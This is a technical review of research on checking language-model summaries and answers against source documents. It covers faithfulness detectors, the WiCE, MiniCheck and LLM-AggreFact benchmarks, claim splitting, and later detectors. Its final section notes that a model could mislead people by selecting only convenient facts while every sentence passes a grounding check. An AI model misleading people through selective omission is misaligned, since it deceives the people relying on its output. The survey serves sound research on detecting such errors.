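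By majority vote of three readers, GPT-3 wrote the best summary for 58% of the CNN articles and 57% of the BBC articles. BRIO came second on CNN with 36%, and T0 came second on BBC with 30%. Readers often disagreed, and all three chose GPT-3 for fewer than 30% of the articles. GPT-3's summaries were nine words longer on average, but the difference in length barely correlated with the votes.

On the BBC articles, a majority of raters chose BRIO's summary as the worst 56% of the time, often because it was misleading or incorrect. This fits the known faults of XSum's training data, though the experiment may also have contributed to the errors. About 30% of BRIO's first attempts were unusable fragments. The researchers picked a better alternative where they could. Otherwise, they removed the article's first sentence to imitate XSum's format, which often led to factual errors.

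The automatic scores did not match these preferences. On 500 older CNN articles, GPT-3 scored 24.7 on ROUGE-L and BRIO scored 31.4. Detectors that need no reference summary also did not reproduce the human ranking across both CNN/DailyMail and XSum. DAE gave GPT-3's summaries an average score of 0.67 on CNN and 0.64 on XSum, and gave BRIO's 0.76 and 0.30. The researchers noticed that scores tended to fall as summaries used more wording that was not in the article. DAE and some other detectors had also been trained with reference summaries as examples of correct text, so they may have learned to favour that style.

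This is strong evidence against using ROUGE to compare GPT-3 with older systems, but weaker evidence against the faithfulness detectors. Readers chose the summaries they preferred overall, and a summary that copies more may well be less pleasant to read but more faithful. The evidence against the detectors is mainly the researchers' observation that they rarely found factual errors in GPT-3's summaries, and they did not publish error labels that would allow a direct test. GPT-3 was also not always accurate. When asked who was a defendant or under investigation in an article about classified documents at Donald Trump's Mar-a-Lago home, it listed the FBI and the Department of Justice as well as Trump.

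Godbole and Jia later used human labels to confirm the bias towards copied wording. They tested five newer detectors on 14 datasets and found that all five tended to reject supported claims that heavily paraphrased the source. In summaries and long answers, the detectors caught only about half of the unsupported claims that shared most of their wording with the source.

### Wikipedia sentences and the pages they cite

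Researchers were also using entailment models to check claims outside news summaries. *WiCE* (Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset built from Wikipedia sentences and the web pages they cite. Its claims come from ordinary writing, whereas many entailment datasets use statements written specifically to be true or false. The evidence for each claim averages about 120 sentences. In a sample of 50 claims that had at least some support, 68% required an inference from the evidence, compared with 24% in FEVER, a well-known fact-checking dataset.

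A Wikipedia sentence often makes several claims, so the researchers first split it with a method called Claim-Split, which gave GPT-3.5 six examples and the instruction "Segment the following sentence into individual facts." The method sometimes missed information. For example, one sentence describes Howard, who lives in London with his wife Cerys, a doctor, and their dog. Its subclaims include "Howard lives in Camden, London" and "Howard's wife Cerys is a doctor", but omit that Howard and Cerys live together. Crowdworkers checked 700 sentences and found that the subclaims covered everything in 92.3% of them, and that 97.7% of the subclaims were correct. The researchers corrected the mistakes by hand before using these sentences for evaluation.

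Annotators then labelled each subclaim as supported, partially supported or not supported by the cited pages. They also marked the supporting sentences and any unsupported words in the subclaim. A claim counts as supported if all its subclaims are supported, not supported if none has any support, and partially supported otherwise. In the development set, 33.0% of claims were supported, 54.7% partially supported and 12.3% not supported. An ordinary entailment dataset would label most of the last two groups "neutral", although an editor would handle them quite differently.

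These figures do not measure how well Wikipedia's citations support its text. The researchers had removed sentences with only one subclaim or more than six, as well as those that a weaker entailment model judged fully supported. After these and other, more technical exclusions, only 16.3% of the original sentences remained. The researchers also believed that many of the unsupported claims were true but that the cited page lacked the evidence.

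In the main test, a model classified each claim as fully supported or not. Its F1 score combines precision, the share of accepted claims that are supported, and recall, the share of supported claims that the model accepts. The models processed each page in chunks of up to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) and kept the highest entailment score from any chunk.

| Method | Claim-level F1 |
|---|---|
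| Accept every claim | 49.6 |
| Best off-the-shelf entailment model | 64.3 |
| Same model, fine-tuned on WiCE | 72.1 |
| Fine-tuned model, given the correct evidence | 78.0 |
| Humans (50 claims) | 83.3 |

Finding the right evidence was a large part of the difficulty. Giving the fine-tuned model the sentences that annotators had selected closed about half of its gap to human performance. When models had to find those sentences themselves, the best one reached an F1 of 67.4, against 90.9 for humans. Context also mattered. The best off-the-shelf model scored only 48.0 when it read one sentence at a time, slightly below the score from accepting every claim.

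GPT-4 was better at checking subclaims, the smaller claims within a sentence, than whole sentences. Given the correct evidence for 100 examples of each, it had an F1 of 91.1 on subclaims, close to the human score of 94.4, but only 61.0 on whole sentences. This suggested that splitting sentences into subclaims might make checking easier.

To test this, the researchers scored each subclaim separately and combined the scores with a harmonic mean, which a single low score can pull down sharply. With nine scores of 0.95 and one of 0.05, the harmonic mean is 0.34, while the plain average that DAE first used is 0.86. They then measured the probability that a supported claim would score higher than an unsupported one, which is 50% for random guessing. Across WiCE and three other datasets, splitting claims improved results in nine of ten comparisons, and five of the improvements were statistically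 significant. On long claims from VitaminC, another fact-checking dataset, splitting raised this probability from 80.2% to 87.2% for a smaller model, but only from 90.6% to 92.8% for a larger one. The group later found that splitting is often unnecessary with stronger detectors.

Splitting can also remove context that a claim needs, as when a subclaim about what "the fresco" depicts does not identify the fresco. Adding the surrounding Wikipedia text did not improve the models' results, probably because the cited pages were already about the right subject. The researchers expected context to matter much more when a program has to search for the evidence itself, since it could find a page about a different fresco.

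## Checking language-model output against documents, 2024–2026

By 2024 people were asking language models for answers and explanations as well as summaries. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) introduced a small error detector meant to work for all three. The detector judges whole sentences, as an entailment model does. It was trained partly on synthetic data, although synthetic errors had been nearly useless on XSum three years earlier.

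### One task for three kinds of output

A summarizer has its source from the start. A retrieval-based system first searches for documents and then writes an answer from them. A model that answers from memory has no source, but a checker can look for evidence afterwards. Researchers had mostly treated these cases as separate problems. Tang, Laban and Durrett argued that all of them need the same operation, which is to check a statement against a grounding document, the text that is supposed to support it. For a sentence *c* and documents *D<sub>1</sub>*, *D<sub>2</sub>* and so on, the verdict is

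$$V(c)=\max_j M(D_j,c)$$

where *M* is 1 if the detector finds that the document supports the sentence and 0 if not. One supporting document is therefore enough. The formula assumes that no sentence needs evidence from two documents at once, and that a reader can understand each sentence without the ones before it.

The cost of each check matters because even a short text can require many. In one earlier dataset, biographies of 110 to 150 words contained 26 to 41 atomic facts, another term for subclaims. Checking each fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 model calls per biography.

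The paper illustrates the difficulty with a model-written summary of an interview about airlines. The summary says that some airlines argue that weather and labor problems are beyond their control, but experts disagree. This sentence contains four atomic facts, because the airlines' argument and the experts' disagreement each apply to both weather and labor. In the interview, a speaker called Trippler accepts the airlines' excuse about weather and rejects only the one about labor. Three of the facts are therefore correct, and the claim that experts disagree about weather is wrong. A detector has to separate and check all four facts, and connect remarks by two speakers, to find this error.

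### Making training data by deletion

Existing entailment datasets had few examples this complex, and human-labelled errors were too scarce to train on. The researchers therefore used GPT-4 to make examples in two ways. One starts from a human-written claim and produces documents to go with it:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic facts.
2. GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact that support it only in combination. For example, the fact that a museum is older than the station next to it could become one sentence dating the museum and another dating the station.
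3. GPT-4 writes a document that conveys all of these sentences but doesn't state the conclusions. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes the document again without one of the sentences. If a further check finds that the remaining sentence and the other facts do not imply the affected fact, the new document counts as not supporting the claim.
5. The researchers recombine the facts into shorter claims and label those too.

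Four facts give 15 combinations. If a document lacks a sentence needed for one fact, it supports the seven combinations without that fact but not the eight that include it.

The other method starts from human-written documents, which are closer to what a detector is used on in practice. The researchers cut each document into three parts and had GPT-4 summarize each part in a sentence. They assumed these summaries were faithful because the parts were short. Then they deleted each sentence of a part in turn and checked which facts in the summary the remaining sentences still supported. They also paired each summary with the other two parts, which sometimes support a fact in different words.

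The earlier synthetic data had errors inserted into the summaries, so a detector could learn to recognize corrupted text without learning to compare it with the source. The new data pairs the same claim with documents that support it and documents that don't, so the claim's wording doesn't reveal the label. GPT-4 still made many of the judgments used to assign the labels, so MiniCheck may have learned some of GPT-4's mistakes.

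To build MiniCheck, the researchers trained Flan-T5, a model with 770 million parameters, on 14,000 synthetic examples and 21,000 from ANLI, an entailment dataset. Their comparisons suggest that the synthetic data mattered more than the choice of model. MiniCheck had an average balanced accuracy of 74.7% on their benchmark, compared with 61.4% for the same Flan-T5 trained on all of ANLI without the synthetic data. The synthetic examples also improved AlignScore, previously the best small detector, from 70.4% to 72.7%, although it had already trained on 4.7 million examples.

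### The 2024 results

The benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, combines ten human-labelled datasets, including AggreFact and WiCE, and has about 13,000 test examples. Its errors are real, and most come from recent language models. Each detector used one threshold for all ten datasets. The table gives balanced accuracy and the cost of running the whole test at 2024 prices.

| Detector | All ten datasets | CNN/DailyMail summaries | ExpertQA | Cost |
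|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | 66.7% | 59.2% | $107 |
| MiniCheck (Flan-T5) | 74.7% | 69.9% | 59.0% | $0.24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74.1% | 65.2% | 58.8% | $165 |
| AlignScore | 70.4% | 52.4% | 58.3% | $0.20 |
| QAFactEval | 66.5% | 54.3% | 56.0% | $1.87 |
| DAE | 64.9% | 50.8% | 56.2% | $0.26 |

In 2024 MiniCheck, a small detector, scored within a point of GPT-4 at less than a four-hundredth of the cost. GPT-4 was among the strongest models then available but is now several generations old, so the result doesn't show how MiniCheck compares with today's best models.

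The average also does not show that all 18 systems tested did poorly on ExpertQA, in which specialists wrote the questions and language models and search engines supplied the answers. Mistral Large scored highest, at 60.0%.

Splitting sentences into atomic facts brought no consistent gain. It raised GPT-4's average by 0.3 points and AlignScore's by 1.1, but lowered MiniCheck's by 1.4, and it doubled the cost of using GPT-4, to $212. These results contradict the group's finding on WiCE, though even there the larger model had gained less. The researchers had averaged the facts' scores on WiCE, while here one rejected fact was enough to fail the sentence. A detector that wrongly rejects 5% of sound facts would, if its mistakes were independent, fail about 19% of sound sentences with four facts each. Splitting may still help a program find evidence, since it can then search for each fact separately.

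Tang, Laban and Durrett acknowledged that MiniCheck does not show which words in a sentence are wrong, something DAE was designed to do. A user can partly locate an error by splitting the sentence into separate facts and checking each one. They also noted that their datasets rarely require evidence from widely separated passages or several documents, and that they had trained the model only on English.

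### How much context a claim needs

Decontextualization means rewriting a claim so that a reader can understand it without the sentences around it. As with the added context on WiCE, it did not improve results on LLM-AggreFact, where each claim already came with its documents. It matters more when a program has to search for evidence. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) give the example of a claim that Ann Jansson won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the original text was about the Swedish footballer, a page about another Ann Jansson could make the false claim look true. Adding "the Swedish footballer" prevents the confusion. But if the claim also included her birth date and club, a page that confirmed the original claim without mentioning those details would no longer fully support it. Gunjal and Durrett therefore proposed choosing, from the rewrites that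 identify the subject unambiguously, the one that the most documents support.

They prompted GPT-4 Turbo to decide whether a name was ambiguous, choose a distinguishing detail and add it. On 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name, this raised accuracy from 68.7% to 74.7%. A simpler prompt that just asked for a standalone claim reached 76.2%. But most of the claims were true, and on the false ones the simpler prompt was 33.6% accurate, compared with 38.8% for the new method. Balanced accuracy was about 59% for the simpler prompt and 60% for the new method, so neither made checking reliable. The new method's main advantage was that it added less unnecessary detail. In a hand-checked sample of 25 claims, 52% of its rewrites met both criteria, compared with 16% for the simpler prompt.

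### Correcting the errors a detector finds

A detector can also guide corrections. In *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback*, Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used MiniCheck to flag suspect sentences in a summary. A second model identified the wrong words, described the error and suggested a fix, and a third made the edits. With fine-tuned Llama 3 models in the last two roles, GPT-4 rated 17% of the revised dialogue summaries better than the originals and 1% worse. When a fine-tuned Llama 3 was prompted only to make the summary more consistent with its source, the figures were 11% and 1%. GPT-4 had also generated the training examples for the Llama models, so its ratings were not fully independent.

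When the detector MiniCheck selected the sentences, the fine-tuned Llama 3 critic described the same error as the human annotators in 58% of cases. Without MiniCheck, the critic almost always answered that there was no error. GPT-4 did better without MiniCheck, finding the annotators' error in 76% of cases by itself and in 61% after MiniCheck had filtered the sentences. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that the procedure cannot fix an error that the detector misses.

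### Claims open to interpretation

Some disagreements about support are not mistakes by anyone. The borderline inferences that Goyal and Durrett had considered rare in 2021 are common in summaries of fiction. Subbiah, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Is the Top Still Spinning?*, discuss a story in which strange figures take someone away. A summary calls the figures aliens, which many readers accept, though the story never says so. The researchers, who included Durrett and Tang, found four sources of ambiguity:

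- wording that only partly matches the story
- small details that the summary assumes
- missing steps in a chain of causes
- explicit statements of what the author had left open.

Summaries by graduate students were about as ambiguous as those by language models. All three annotators agreed on 76% of the students' claims and 73% of the models'.

Subbiah and colleagues proposed having a language model rewrite each claim until it is unambiguous, then using the size of the change to measure how ambiguous the original was. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the rewriting, the share of claims on which all three annotators agreed rose from 36% to 57%. Part of this gain may come from corrected errors, because the share of claims that most annotators considered faithful rose from 20% to 89%. The method detected ambiguous claims with a balanced accuracy of 69%, only slightly better than asking Claude directly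 with a few examples (66%).

### Later detectors and a criticism of the benchmark

The group later opened a public ranking for LLM-AggreFact and added an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth. According to the announcement, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B ranked first at the time, ahead of much larger 2024 models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large 2. The company Bespoke Labs had trained the seven-billion-parameter model on synthetic data from Llama 3.1.

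In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model to write a short explanation before its verdict. They report a balanced accuracy of 78.1% on LLM-AggreFact, slightly above MiniCheck-7B's 77.4%. But they trained it on the benchmark's development set, whose examples come from the same datasets as the test set, while the MiniCheck models were designed to work on datasets they had not seen. The higher score therefore doesn't show that the new model is the better detector in general.

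Results outside the benchmark favour it more clearly. On SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, it scored 64.7%, while MiniCheck-7B scored 50.0%, the same as guessing. Both did poorly on arithmetic, scoring 52.2% and 51.3% respectively on claims that Rao and colleagues created from school mathematics problems.

The researchers credit the explanations, because a version trained to give only the verdict fell to 57.5% on LLM-AggreFact. But that version also scored 21.7% on SciFact, where a model that had learned nothing would score about 50% by guessing. Something else probably went wrong in its training or output, so the comparison may exaggerate the value of explanations.

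In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), from the same group, examined what LLM-AggreFact tests. They had GPT-4o-mini explain its verdicts on the development set and sorted the explanations by type of reasoning. In most, the model simply found a passage that matched the claim. It rarely combined several pieces of information, except on the CNN/DailyMail portion, where about half of cases required it, and it hardly ever worked through a claim step by step. They concluded that a high score mainly reflects the ability to locate a passage and recognize simple entailment. But they had discarded the roughly 21% of examples on which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the human label. Those probably included many of the hardest, so the benchmark may be more demanding than they concluded.

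Their opening example still shows a weakness. The claim is that water boils at 100°C, and the document gives the boiling point as 212°F, which is the same temperature. MiniCheck-7B rejected the claim. A one-billion-parameter model that explains its verdicts accepted it, but its explanation equated 100°C with 100°F before giving the correct conversion.

Long research reports are harder to check because a claim may draw on many papers and cite none of them. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) also argues that checking a claim against its citation confuses support from one text with support from the scientific consensus, since the cited paper may be outdated or disputed. The researchers asked specialists with PhD-level training to check claims from reports in their own fields, and hid 143 claims with known answers among them. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims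 correctly. Since 120 of these contained deliberate errors, most of the specialists' mistakes must have been accepting false claims. After three rounds of reviewing evidence from AI agents that disagreed with them, they reached 90.9% accuracy.

Huang and colleagues also built an agent that searches the literature, reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions. It was 83.4% accurate on the resulting benchmark, compared with 58.5% for the best of four older systems that mostly match claims to search snippets. Versions of the agent took part in the review rounds that shaped the benchmark's labels, which may have favoured it. The agent cost $1.16 per claim, nearly five times what MiniCheck cost for all 13,000 examples, though MiniCheck is given its documents and does not have to find them.

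### Grounding checks and trustworthy behavior

A grounding check compares a statement with a document, so it doesn't rely on the model's stated confidence or its explanation of how it reached an answer. A detector can flag a made-up figure even when the model's explanation sounds plausible.

A statement that passes the check may still be false if its source is wrong. The check also does not detect omissions. A summary of a drug trial could describe the benefits accurately and leave out the side effects, and every sentence would pass. The check cannot show whether a model is honest, because a model could mislead people by selecting only convenient facts, and an unsupported statement may be an innocent misreading.

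Durrett's group limits its task to "grounded factuality", which the leaderboard announcement defines as whether the given context logically supports a statement. This excludes whether models answer correctly from memory. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, discusses factuality more broadly. Durrett was one of the workshop's four discussion leads, but the report summarizes the views of working groups and doesn't identify his own. It names better factuality and logical reasoning in foundation models (large general-purpose models) as a research area critical to safety, and notes that safety in generative AI "could mean no hallucinations".

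The workshop report does not discuss grounding checks, but two of its points apply to them. Its section on defining safety counts a model as unsafe if it makes a correct prediction for the wrong reasons. A grounding check would not catch this because it examines the answer, not the reasoning behind it. The report also notes that a system in operation is difficult to monitor because there is no ground truth to compare it with. A grounding document can partly serve as ground truth, but only for the statements it covers and only if the document is correct.
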